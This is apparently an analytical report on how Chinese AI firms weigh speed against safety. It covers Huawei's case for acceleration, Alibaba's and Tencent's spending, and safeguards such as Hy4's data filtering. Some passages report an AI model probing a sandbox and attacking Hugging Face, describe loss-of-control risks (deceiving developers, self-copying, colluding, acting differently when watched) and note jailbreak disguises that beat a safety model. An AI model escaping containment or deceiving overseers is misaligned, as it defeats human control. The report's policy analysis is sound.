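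Xu argues that American laboratories have more capable models because they have more computing power, and that some dangers appear only in very capable models. Chinese developers therefore haven't encountered these dangers and can't judge the American warnings from experience. He concludes that they should carry on, faster, until they can. He also has to assume that there will still be time to act when the danger appears, but he doesn't argue for this.

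Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, supports the claim about capability. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that she told the Wall Street Journal that AI was advancing faster in the United States, so people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs". Unlike Huawei, she has no commercial interest in selling chips. But the possibility that Americans see more danger is no reason to go faster, and could equally be a reason to listen to them.

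Qian and Xu are probably right that some dangers don't show up in weaker models. A model that is bad at hacking won't break out of a test environment, whatever it is inclined to do, and one that loses track of a job after an hour can't carry out a plan that takes a week. Such a model could pass every safety test, and its developers would still learn little about how safe the next one will be. In his speech on the day of the roundtable, Wang said that AI agents could now work continuously for hours and would take on tasks lasting months by 2030. Developers may well find problems in the 2030 agents that don't appear in today's.

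### Learning from other people's accidents

People can know about a risk without feeling it themselves. Countries that have never had a serious nuclear accident changed their safety rules after Chernobyl. The attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge two months before Xu spoke, and OpenAI said in the same week as the roundtable that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Chinese developers can check their own systems for the same weaknesses before those systems are strong enough to exploit them. They can also deliberately train a small model to misbehave and see whether their safeguards catch it.

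Chinese officials were already doing some of this. Reuters reports that China was drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, and developing standards and security assessments to deal with risks such as agents that get around controls or attack outside systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, *Qiushi* published the warning without first having to train a frontier model, and Huang's remark that nobody in China talks about doom no longer holds.

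Xu could give a better reply to this than he gave at the roundtable. Outsiders have to take the American laboratories' warnings on trust if only those laboratories know how capable their models are. The laboratories choose what to disclose, and they compete with the companies they are warning. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that a call to slow down is meant to protect the American lead. Direct experience would settle the matter. Safety engineers also learn things from handling a dangerous system that they would not learn from reading about it.

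This is a good reason to want evidence that Chinese scientists can check. American laboratories could publish their incident records or let foreign researchers repeat the tests. Either would be quicker and much safer than building an equally strong model. If the laboratories refused, Xu's suspicion would be more credible.

Another reporter at the roundtable asked Xu what kind of cooperation on AI he hoped for between China and the United States. Xu said that all Chinese entrepreneurs wanted the two countries to live in peace, without governments interfering in market competition. He does not mention safety in the published answer.

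### Open models and a faster pace

Xu's advice is more dangerous to follow when models are open-weight. Outsiders can examine such a model and see roughly what it can do, as Xu rightly says, but only after its release, when the maker can no longer recall it. If the first Chinese model with a seriously dangerous ability is open, its developers may feel the risk at the same time as everyone who has downloaded it.

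Openness also speeds up every developer. Kristy Loke of MATS Research, who studies how China governs AI, told Bloomberg News (2026) that open source was a crucial part of the country's strategy for catching up, because "everyone is building on top of each other". A careful laboratory that publishes a strong model therefore helps careless ones advance faster too. Loke expected regulators to adjust their oversight and reserve the toughest limits for frontier companies, without giving up openness.

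Developers could avoid much of this problem by testing each model thoroughly and keeping it closed if it fails. Xu didn't propose this, but it is compatible with his argument. The policy may also change without his involvement. Graylin and colleagues found that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, even as the press reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones.

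### How far behind is China?

The size of the gap matters to Xu's argument because it determines how long Chinese developers have before they face the dangers themselves. In mid-September, two days before he spoke, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the technology gap with the United States. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed cites export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

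Even a nine-month gap is short. In about April 2027, a Chinese model nine months behind would reach the level of the one that attacked Hugging Face. If Chinese developers cut the gap to six months, they would get there in January. They would find out three months sooner whether the Americans were right, but would have three months less to prepare. The time to prepare is worth more than the earlier answer, since the Americans have already described what happened.

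These dates are only illustrative. Gaps in general ability don't reliably match gaps in dangerous abilities, and a model that trails by nine months in mathematics might trail by three in hacking or 15 in biology. OpenAI's internal models may also be ahead of the public ones that people use for comparison, which would lengthen the wait. Xu needs a figure for how far Chinese models trail on tests of specific dangers, such as escaping a sealed computer or giving useful help with a virus. If they trailed by several years, Chinese developers would have much less reason to slow down today.

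Hardware could widen or narrow the gap. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on the latest foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. One person they spoke to rated Huawei's chips below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. But Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to try to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, within two years. He estimated that current models have about 5 trillion. Larger models are not always more capable, but if these plans succeed, Chinese developers should feel the risks before long, even without the extra speed Xu recommends.

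Xu's critics should admit that a slowdown could be unfair to China, because freezing work at every laboratory today would keep the American ones in front. But a limit on the most capable models could avoid this, because developers who were behind could keep going until they reached it. On the day Xu's remarks appeared, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, asked Chinese laboratories to help pace the development of the most advanced AI. A public decision by China to accelerate makes such an agreement less likely, since American companies that slowed down would lose their lead. Harari had described this way of thinking at Davos, with Ren sitting beside him.

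### What Huawei would gain

Huawei would make money from the faster development Xu recommends. In his speech, Wang put computing power at the centre of Huawei's AI strategy and said the company would earn its money from hardware. According to Reuters, Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment that Chinese developers need to train advanced AI, in a chip market worth $50 billion. In the digest, Xu's answer about the slowdown directly follows one about the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's new chip for training models. He expected to supply the chip in volume from the end of 2026 or early 2027 and thought a great many models would train on it from then on, so a limit on training large models would come just as those sales began.

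In the short run, the incentive is weaker than it looks. Xu said Huawei supplies as many chips as it can make and still falls far short of Chinese demand. Customers who wanted to go faster this year therefore could not buy more chips from Huawei. Xu did not expect the world's supply to match demand until about 2029, and thought China might take longer. In the longer run, Huawei wants its suppliers to build more factories, which they will do only if they believe that demand will last.

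Huawei's leaders don't always talk up demand. Ren told the programming contestants in November 2025 that a surplus of computing power was inevitable, even though Huawei sells it. Xu's account of the shortage suggests that Ren was wrong, at least for the next few years.

Xu's argument may still be true despite Huawei's commercial interest in opposing a slowdown. Whether weak models hide dangers depends on the models, and Qian reached a similar view without Huawei's incentives. The American laboratories also have an interest, since a slowdown could preserve their lead, but their warnings might still be true. Huang has the same commercial reason as Xu to oppose a slowdown, but Xu conceded more. Huang denied that safety and speed conflict, while Xu allowed that the Americans might be seeing something real and that the Chinese might one day agree with them.

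Huawei's commercial interest matters more for the questions Xu left open. He did not say what would count as feeling the risk, or who would decide that China had reached that point. Huawei's customers would probably know first, because they would be training the models. If they reported a danger serious enough to justify slowing down, they would delay their own products and Huawei would sell fewer chips.

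## What do the companies tell investors about AI risk, and what are they spending?

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have to explain their AI spending to investors every three months, but Huawei, which is owned by its employees, does not. The dangers the three companies discuss in their results and earnings calls are mostly dangers to revenue, such as a chip shortage. Alibaba is the best-documented case. Its leaders did not mention AI safety, loss of control or misuse in their latest annual letter to shareholders or in their prepared remarks on the August 2026 earnings call. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was higher than operating profit at both Alibaba and Tencent.

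### AGI as a business goal

On 20 February 2025, Eddie Wu told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" (Fortune, 2025). He called it an opportunity that comes once every several decades, and said Alibaba would spend more on AI infrastructure in the next three years than in the past ten. His reason, according to Alibaba (2025), was that AGI would very likely make AI the largest industry in the world. He compared AI to electricity and cloud computing to the grid. Alibaba noted that he mentioned AI more than 20 times. The company's shares rose by as much as 11% in New York that day, which Fortune attributed partly to the AI plans.

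Joe Tsai and Wu returned to AGI in the letter that opens Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), dated 20 May. They begin by announcing a "critical inflection point" in AGI's development, without defining AGI. They predict that vast numbers of agents will do a growing share of the work in the digital economy and become the main interface between people and the digital world. The rest of the letter is about chips, models, shopping and 30-minute delivery. Shareholders expect optimism in such a letter. But if people deal with the digital world mainly through agents, they will also depend on agents to tell them what is happening there, so they will find it harder to notice when an agent has done something wrong.

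The August call was more detailed. StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* has the complete prepared remarks by Wu and the chief financial officer, Toby Xu. Wu said that the week before, Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the model in its self-improvement experiments. He gave a commercial reason for the release, saying that a thriving community around open models brings customers to Alibaba's cloud.

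Nobody can reverse that release, and if criminals used the model for a serious attack, Alibaba could face lawsuits and new restrictions abroad. A sentence about how Alibaba had tested the model would therefore have been useful even to listeners who cared only about money. According to StatementDog's summary, one analyst asked how competition from open-source models would affect profit margins. Management replied that a thriving open-source ecosystem was good for the platform in the long run.

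An analyst could raise safety as a financial question, for example by asking Wu what test result would make Alibaba hold back its next model and how much revenue that would delay.

### Bad news that investors do hear

Alibaba's leaders do discuss some unpleasant subjects on these calls. On 19 November 2026 Wu said that changing policies on computing power around the world would affect Alibaba's long-term plans for data centres. The company might lower both its computing power target and its total investment, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). He expected new export controls and uncertain supplies to hold cloud revenue growth to 30–45% the next year. The previous forecast was 50%, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). Alibaba's shares had risen more than 3% before trading opened in New York but closed down 1.26%.

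In November 2023, Alibaba cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud division, blaming uncertainty over American chip export controls. So its leaders will reconsider very large plans, and tell investors why, when a danger threatens the business directly. This makes the absence of AI safety from the August remarks a little more informative, because a preference for good news doesn't fully explain it.

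Management had been more optimistic in November 2025, when it told analysts that there would be no AI bubble for the next three years, according to The Low Down, a business newsletter. That is consistent with Tsai's warning in March, which was mainly about American data centres, if Chinese demand was stronger. The problem Wu described a year later was a shortage of computing power, whereas people who fear a bubble usually worry that companies will build too much of it.

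Tencent's executives told investors in November 2026 that AI could not yet handle the whole process of making a game, according to 张 (2026), *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%，管理层称“AI现阶段无法支撑游戏全流程开发”*. This limit matters to shareholders because Tencent earns so much from games. News reports of such calls focus on what might move the share price, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone also mentioned misuse or control.

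Some figures that companies present as successes also bear on control. Tencent reported in its results filing that WorkBuddy's ten million or more daily users consume over 100 trillion tokens a day in total, or up to ten million each. Most of these are probably text that the assistant reads, often several times over, rather than text it writes. But even if only 1% were new writing, the average user would receive about a novel's worth every day. Few people could check that much, which suggests that a lot of WorkBuddy's work goes unreviewed.

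### What a risk section is for

Alibaba and Baidu are listed in New York, so they file an annual report called Form 20-F with the American securities regulator. The form requires them to describe risks, specific to the company or its industry, that make the shares speculative. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong, where annual reports must describe the main risks and uncertainties a company faces.

These sections protect the company as well as its investors. American law shields a company from lawsuits over an incorrect forecast if the forecast came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That is also why Alibaba's August call began with a reminder that its forecasts were subject to risks and uncertainties. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list anything that might lower the share price. For an AI company, this could include a customer suing over harmful output, a regulator refusing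 to approve a model, hackers stealing data, or a foreign government cutting off chips.

Loss of control doesn't fit such a list very well, because the section is written for shareholders and has to describe harm to the company. If an agent broke into another firm's network, for instance, the section would cover the legal liability and damage to reputation. A catastrophe that affected everyone would hardly be specific to Baidu or Alibaba. A company could therefore leave out loss of control even if its chief executive worried about it. It could also include it when nobody there was worried, since an extra warning takes almost no effort to add and may help in court.

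A risk disclosure is more informative when it describes something that has already happened, so a change from "could" to "did" would deserve more attention than a new paragraph about superintelligence. In 2023 an American appeals court let shareholders proceed with a case against Facebook, which had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agents had escaped from a test environment would take a legal risk if it told investors only that this might happen.

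### Alibaba's plans

In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It had spent half of that by the end of June 2026, according to StatementDog. Its capital spending in the third quarter was another 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% on a year earlier, according to *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元，88VIP会员增至约6600万，闲鱼日活同比增长23%* (陈, 2026). If all of that counts towards the plan, Alibaba had spent about 240 billion yuan by the end of September.

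Alibaba's rate of spending has roughly doubled. In November 2025 it reported capital spending of about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters. It spent almost as much in the middle two quarters of 2026. At that rate, the 380 billion yuan it first announced would run out in about May 2027, nine months early. Wu said in September 2025 that more money would follow, according to TechNode, and he now expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. So Alibaba could easily spend more than the original sum even if it lowers its long-term plan.

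Alibaba's spending is an imperfect measure of how fast its AI is growing. The company attributes part of the increase in spending to higher prices for chip components and to the timing of purchases. It also bought more of the ordinary processors that it expects AI agents to need.

Alibaba said in September 2026 that it expected to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2032, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). Twenty gigawatts is nearly the full capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest power station in the world. Wu put the target in doubt two months later. Alibaba also says it can now deliver a very large data centre in 100 days.

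The company also plans to train a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of data it learns from. If Alibaba increased the data in proportion to the size, the new model would take between 4 and 17 times as much computing to train as Qwen3.8-Max. Designs that use only part of the model at a time could reduce this. Safety tests on Qwen3.8-Max would be a poor guide to what its successor can do after such a large increase.

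Including investment, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash in the third quarter than its businesses brought in. In August it sold 80 billion Hong Kong dollars of new shares, with all the proceeds intended for AI. Wu does not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. The buyers of those shares are relying on the data centres to attract paying customers roughly on schedule.

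### Tencent, Baidu and Huawei

王 puts Tencent's third-quarter capital spending at 65.1 billion yuan, while other coverage puts it at 81.4 billion. One figure may count equipment when Tencent pays for it and the other when it arrives. Both exceed the quarter's operating profit of 59.1 billion yuan, and Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* reports that AI spending pushed free cash flow below zero. Tencent can afford this for a while because its games and advertising are very profitable, but its leaders have staked more on AI than a typical remark about "AI for good" suggests.

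Baidu is smaller and under more pressure. Its finance chief, He Haijian, told investors in November 2025 that the company had invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI since March 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. He said the investments were "yielding strong returns", although the company as a whole made a large loss in the quarter.

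A year later the returns were uneven. EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026) breaks down the 13.2 billion yuan that Baidu's AI business brought in during the third quarter of 2026. AI cloud infrastructure, which is mostly rented computing power, grew by 94% to 8.2 billion. Applications stayed at about 2.6 billion, and AI-based marketing fell by 15% to 2.4 billion, so all of the growth came from infrastructure. This pattern is behind Robin Li's warnings of a bubble, because customers are buying much more computing power but aren't spending more on the applications that are supposed to pay for it.

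These figures also give Baidu a reason to want fewer obstacles to AI. Revenue from online advertising, its old core business, fell by 22% to 11.9 billion yuan. A rule that held back AI products would hurt the only part of the company that is growing quickly.

Huawei is unlisted but publishes annual reports. Its 2024 report put research and development spending at 179.7 billion yuan, about a fifth of revenue, but this covers everything from phones to network equipment. Its plans for AI training chips, which it can't yet make fast enough to meet Chinese demand, better indicate what it expects from AI. The staff who own Huawei benefit if those chips sell, much as Alibaba's shareholders benefit when its data centres are full, but no outside analyst questions Huawei's leaders about the chips every quarter.

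### What a delay would cost

Leaders whose companies spend this much on AI may still be sincerely concerned about it, because someone who thinks the technology is dangerous may prefer to build it rather than leave it to a less careful company. But the spending also gives them a reason to play down any danger that would call for delay, and Alibaba's figures allow an estimate of how strong that reason is.

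Toby Xu said in August that a server with AI chips typically earns back its cost within three years and lasts for five. If it earns the same amount each year, the first three years pay for the machine and the last two are profit. A six-month halt that left the server idle would cut its lifetime revenue by a tenth and its profit by a quarter. Wu therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose a rule that would switch servers off.

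A pause in training larger models would cost Alibaba much less at first, and might even raise its profits for a few quarters. Wu said in August that demand for computing would keep exceeding supply, so Alibaba could rent the freed servers to customers. The division that trains its models and runs its AI apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, while the cloud and chip division made 8.8 billion before interest, tax and some other costs.

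A pause would cost Alibaba money later, if customers left for a competitor with a better model. How much it lost would depend on whether its competitors had paused too. An executive who thought only of shareholders might therefore reject a pause by Alibaba alone but accept one that bound everybody. Even a general pause would be a financial risk, though, because the case for 20 gigawatts assumes that AI will keep getting more useful, and demand might level off if the models stopped improving.

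Other precautions cost far less. Alibaba could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and keep the model closed if it does, while still earning money from its data centres. Keeping one model closed would lose Alibaba some of the publicity that brings customers to its cloud, but customers could still pay to use the model there. So the money at stake can explain a reluctance to discuss slowing down much better than it can explain silence about misuse.

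Heavy spending doesn't always keep people quiet about the danger, either. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in mid-2026 and aims for more than 10 in 2027, according to ABC News. That would be half of Alibaba's target, five years earlier. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, still agreed with Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace. Musk may not act on it, and he may expect his competitors to slow down first, but he was evidently willing to tell the public, including investors, that the technology he was paying for was dangerous.

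## What have the four companies done about the dangers their leaders name?

Tencent filtered hacking material out of the training data for its newest model and published a safety card for the model. Alibaba gives away a filter for harmful text, Huawei helped train a model that refuses harmful requests more often, and all four companies have signed voluntary safety commitments. Most of this work deals with misuse, data leaks and forbidden content, and much less of it would help if an AI system stopped doing what people wanted.

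### Tencent's red lines and firewalls

Tencent publishes five principles for responsible AI. It says AI should always serve humanity, and that the company manages the risk of misuse and risks to privacy, data security and fairness. It also promises to tell users what its AI can't do and to contribute to industry standards. In the most concrete principle, Tencent says it has a system with "safety red lines" for spotting and handling risks during development, release and operation.

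The principles contain no red line that outsiders can check, so Tencent could break them without anyone outside the company noticing. Tencent could say, for example, that it won't release a model that lets people with a year of biology training carry out a dangerous procedure they could not manage with a search engine. Scientists could test that with volunteers and a harmless procedure of similar difficulty.

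Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, said that the more capable a model is, the heavier the responsibility for safety, according to China Science Daily's *腾讯朱殿君* (2026). Zhu was speaking on 15 September 2026 at a forum in Jinan during China's annual cybersecurity week. Zhu is also Tencent's editor-in-chief, a post that usually carries responsibility for content at Chinese internet companies.

Most of the measures Zhu listed protect data. During training, Tencent isolates its computing resources so that training data and model files don't leak. When a model is running, special hardware shields users' information from theft and tampering. A firewall checks inputs and outputs for unauthorised access, misuse of computing power and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Other filters catch risky content.

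These are sensible precautions for a company with more than a billion users. But guarding the model files achieves less when the company plans to give the model away, and two months after Zhu's speech anyone could download Hy4.

Zhu's measures for agents come closer to addressing loss of control. Tencent puts agents in a sandbox with clear boundaries and blocks abnormal actions as they happen. An agent needs separate permission for each tool, its actions leave a record, and Tencent checks add-on skills from other companies. Zhu said that agents should be visible, controllable, trustworthy and traceable. *Kekong* ("controllable") has a definite meaning here, which it usually lacks, because Zhu used it for limits on what an agent may do. But Zhu also described the whole defence as *zizhu kekong*, the set phrase for technological self-reliance.

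A sandbox can stop an agent whether a criminal has tricked it or its own aims are faulty. A very capable agent with faulty aims is harder to contain because it can look for gaps in the sandbox, as the OpenAI model did before it attacked Hugging Face. Tencent's sandbox also covers only agents on systems where Tencent's tools are installed, so someone who downloads Hy4 can run it without a sandbox.

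### What Hy4 did not learn

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" material. It filtered out text about writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), taking software apart to see how it works, and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) adds that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, limited its newest model's hacking abilities a month earlier.

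Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than most other safeguards. Retraining can make an open model stop refusing harmful requests, but it is harder to add knowledge that the model never had. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by removing text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models withstood retraining on as many as 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with other safeguards could, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

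The same paper found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. Hy4 can take in about a million tokens at once, roughly seven or eight ordinary books, and Tencent has trained it to search for information and combine what it finds. A hacker could therefore give it the manuals that Tencent left out.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. A model can be good at most things without information on how to grow a virus, but programming skill includes much of what hacking requires. Finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to attack. Tencent has also improved Hy4's programming and its ability to carry out long tasks. According to BigGo Finance, the company says it removed Hy4's hacking abilities and kept its defensive ones, which is a stronger claim than saying it limited them. Researchers could check this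 by having Hy4 try to break into practice networks and comparing its results with those of an unfiltered model that programs equally well.

If the filter does work, it weakens Yao Shunyu's case for openness, which is that open models can help to strengthen defences. Tencent removed material on penetration testing and on taking suspicious software apart, and defenders do both. A hospital that wanted to test its own network would get less help from Hy4 than from an unfiltered model. Tencent may still have made the right choice, since a defender has to repair every flaw to stop an attacker who needs to find only one.

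### The card arrived with the weights

Tencent published the system card it had promised for Hy4. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the card came out on 20 November, the same day as the weights, and that it sets out Tencent's evaluation methods, the results and the known risks. Tencent had said the card would cover its cybersecurity and biological safety evaluations. The company also says that publishing safety results alongside a model is its established practice.

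This is progress because outside scientists can check the claims in a card, and publishing one makes it harder for the company to be vague later. If Tencent reports results from the same tests for each new model, readers can see how fast dangerous abilities are growing.

However, the card's usefulness is limited because the model was already on four download sites by the time outsiders could read it. Hy4 had been available as a product for 16 days, so Tencent could have published the card and waited for comments before releasing the weights. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages that autumn, so a gradual release is possible even for a Chinese company in a hurry.

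The most important detail in the card is which version of Hy4 Tencent tested. Besides the finished model, Tencent released the base model, which has completed the first stage of training but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. Developers teach most refusals after that stage, so the base model has to rely on filtering. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent also supplies materials for retraining Hy4, under a licence that lets anyone modify it and sell the result. Testing the finished model as released would therefore show little about what a determined user could do. A useful test would have Tencent's staff retrain the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then measure how much it would help such a user.

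### What outsiders found in Alibaba's models

In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that sort requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Developers can attach them to their own products. The categories include violence, self-harm, personal data, politically sensitive topics and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The Chinese word *anquan* covers all of these. A filter that looks for politically sensitive text is of no use against an agent that has broken into a server. Anyone who downloads a Qwen model can also leave the filter out.

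Others have tested Alibaba's models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government-affiliated think tank whose head warned about weapons at WAIC in 2025, assessed the risk of 15 Chinese models that July, including nine Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk.

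CAICT has anonymised most of its results, but at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium risk or worse, because only four of the 15 models did better than medium.

It is less clear what those ratings measured. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says CAICT's original benchmark covered content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. CAICT published a new version in February 2026 with much more emphasis on the dangers of the most advanced models. A medium rating from 2025 may therefore mean that people could trick the model into writing something forbidden, and it doesn't cover Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released a year later.

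The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its December 2025 safety index, the lowest grade among the eight companies it assessed. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so a customer or regulator can't tell from the grade whether Alibaba does little safety work or does more than it discloses.

Alibaba sometimes keeps a model closed. Laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that the company took a more closed approach to certain models for business reasons, not technical or political ones. Alibaba could also keep a model closed if the model failed a safety test.

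### Huawei and Baidu

In September 2025, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a safety-focused model it made with Zhejiang University by retraining an open DeepSeek model on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Huawei said the model blocked nearly 100% of common harmful requests, including abusive speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The rate fell to 40% when testers disguised the requests, for example as role-play or in code.

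Huawei deserves credit for publishing the worse figure, which is the one that matters because criminals, unlike casual users, disguise their requests. If the model blocks 40% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three disguises has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. This project also concerned what people ask a model to write.

Huawei's largest contribution to AI is hardware, which could support safety measures that a chatbot company can't offer. A supplier of computing clusters could ask customers whether they are training very large models, or build chips that report how much computing a job has used. Buyers may well reject this, since many of them chose Chinese chips to escape foreign control over their computers. But unlike a content filter, these measures would take effect before a dangerous model existed.

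Baidu's clearest safety record is with its driverless taxis. The equivalent for a language model would be a set of tests and a result that would make the company hold the model back. Neither Robin Li's reported remarks on regulation nor Baidu's four ethical principles set this out, but Baidu has promised to test its models as part of a joint commitment.

### What the companies promised together

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, an association that works closely with CAICT. They promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about how their models work, and advance research on the safety of the most advanced AI.

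The alliance updated the text at WAIC in July 2025. It replaced the promise about research with commitments to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Signatories also agree to take part in international discussions. Concordia AI points out that the new version doesn't define the frontier risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. That omission looks worse now, because a year later Chinese companies were selling agents to millions of office workers.

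Five more companies, including the telephone equipment maker ZTE, joined with the update, bringing the total to 22. CAICT runs a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic and could learn little from them about what any one company does.

A summary of what companies say they do is much weaker evidence than an inspection. CAICT is well placed to inspect them because it also tests models. Most results are anonymous, so a careless company gets the same credit for signing as a careful one. If CAICT published each signatory's results by name, customers could see which companies kept their word.

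The commitments are also weaker than those 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, developers promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16. Western companies have not always kept such promises either, and some have since loosened their own rules. But a company that has named a limit has to explain itself when it changes that limit. It wouldn't have to if it had promised only to test, because it could then release a model whatever the tests showed.

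Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also helped to draft the AI safety report that the World Internet Conference presented in early November 2026, which warned about AI designing pathogens. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that a report the conference published the previous November proposed a way to manage frontier risks centred on the United Nations. Such reports are only advisory. Because many people contributed, it is also impossible to know who wrote the sentence about pathogens and who merely accepted it, but the three companies can't easily claim later that they hadn't been warned.

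### Names on a statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They did not sign the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

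The difference shows how much executives' willingness to sign depends on what they would have to give up. They could sign the 2023 sentence without changing their plans. Signing the 2025 statement meant calling on developers to give up something they were trying to build. Eddie Wu had presented his roadmap to superintelligence four weeks before the 2025 statement appeared, and could hardly have signed it without withdrawing the roadmap.

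A signature from Robin Li, Pony Ma or any of the others would be strong evidence of concern, because signing would carry risk and bring little reward. A missing signature is weak evidence that a leader isn't worried. Both statements came from American organisations, whose staff may never have asked these leaders to sign. A Chinese executive who signed might also seem to criticise government policy, or to side with American companies that want China to slow down. Suppose 95% of Chinese technology bosses who worried about extinction would still not sign, and none of the others would sign. If you thought a leader was equally likely to be worried or not, a missing signature should lower your estimate of the chance that they're worried from 50% to about 49%.

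People who have worked at Chinese companies have signed such warnings. Zhang Yaqin, who was Baidu's president until 2019, signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Tsinghua University. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and Western scientists warned that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control. A Chinese executive can therefore sign such a warning, at least when the meeting is in Shanghai and the company is small. Zhu's signature is less surprising, however, because Zhu had also taken part in the dialogue that produced the text.

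### Guarding against the system itself

Graylin and colleagues left WAIC 2026 with the impression that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of following the rules, rather than something to research for its own sake. Dangerous misuse got fairly little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Hy4's filters, three months later, suggest that Tencent at least has begun to take misuse more seriously, though attention to loss of control has changed less.

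Misuse and loss of control need different tests. To study misuse, testers pose as criminals and see whether the model helps them. To study loss of control, they check what the model does when nobody asks it to misbehave, for instance whether it hides its mistakes, copies itself to another computer or behaves better when there are signs that people are watching. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that can recognise a test may pass it without being safe.

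Chinese scientists already run tests of this sort. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework covering seven dangers. Four concern control: AI that deceives its developers, does AI research without supervision, copies itself, or conspires with other AI systems. Each danger has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that a model should never cross. The laboratory tested 18 leading models and found none over a red line. In August 2026, however, Concordia AI reported that in its own monitoring project, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

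The four companies could therefore adopt a Chinese method now, without accepting an American view of the danger. Some people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them too little computing power for thorough testing. That may be true of a start-up, but it is much less convincing for Alibaba, where 0.1% of one quarter's capital spending is about 50 million yuan, enough to pay for many tests.

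Safeguards are needed most where AI is used to develop AI. In the press release for Hy4, Tencent says that the model is entering the "next stage" of recursive self-improvement and has already made the system for training smaller models of the same design more efficient. This is modest work, and making training more efficient doesn't change a model's goals. Tencent also describes its safeguards, which emphasize cybersecurity and biology. They would make Hy4 less useful to a hacker or a terrorist, but they don't address the risk that Hy4 makes a bad change to its successor and no engineer notices.

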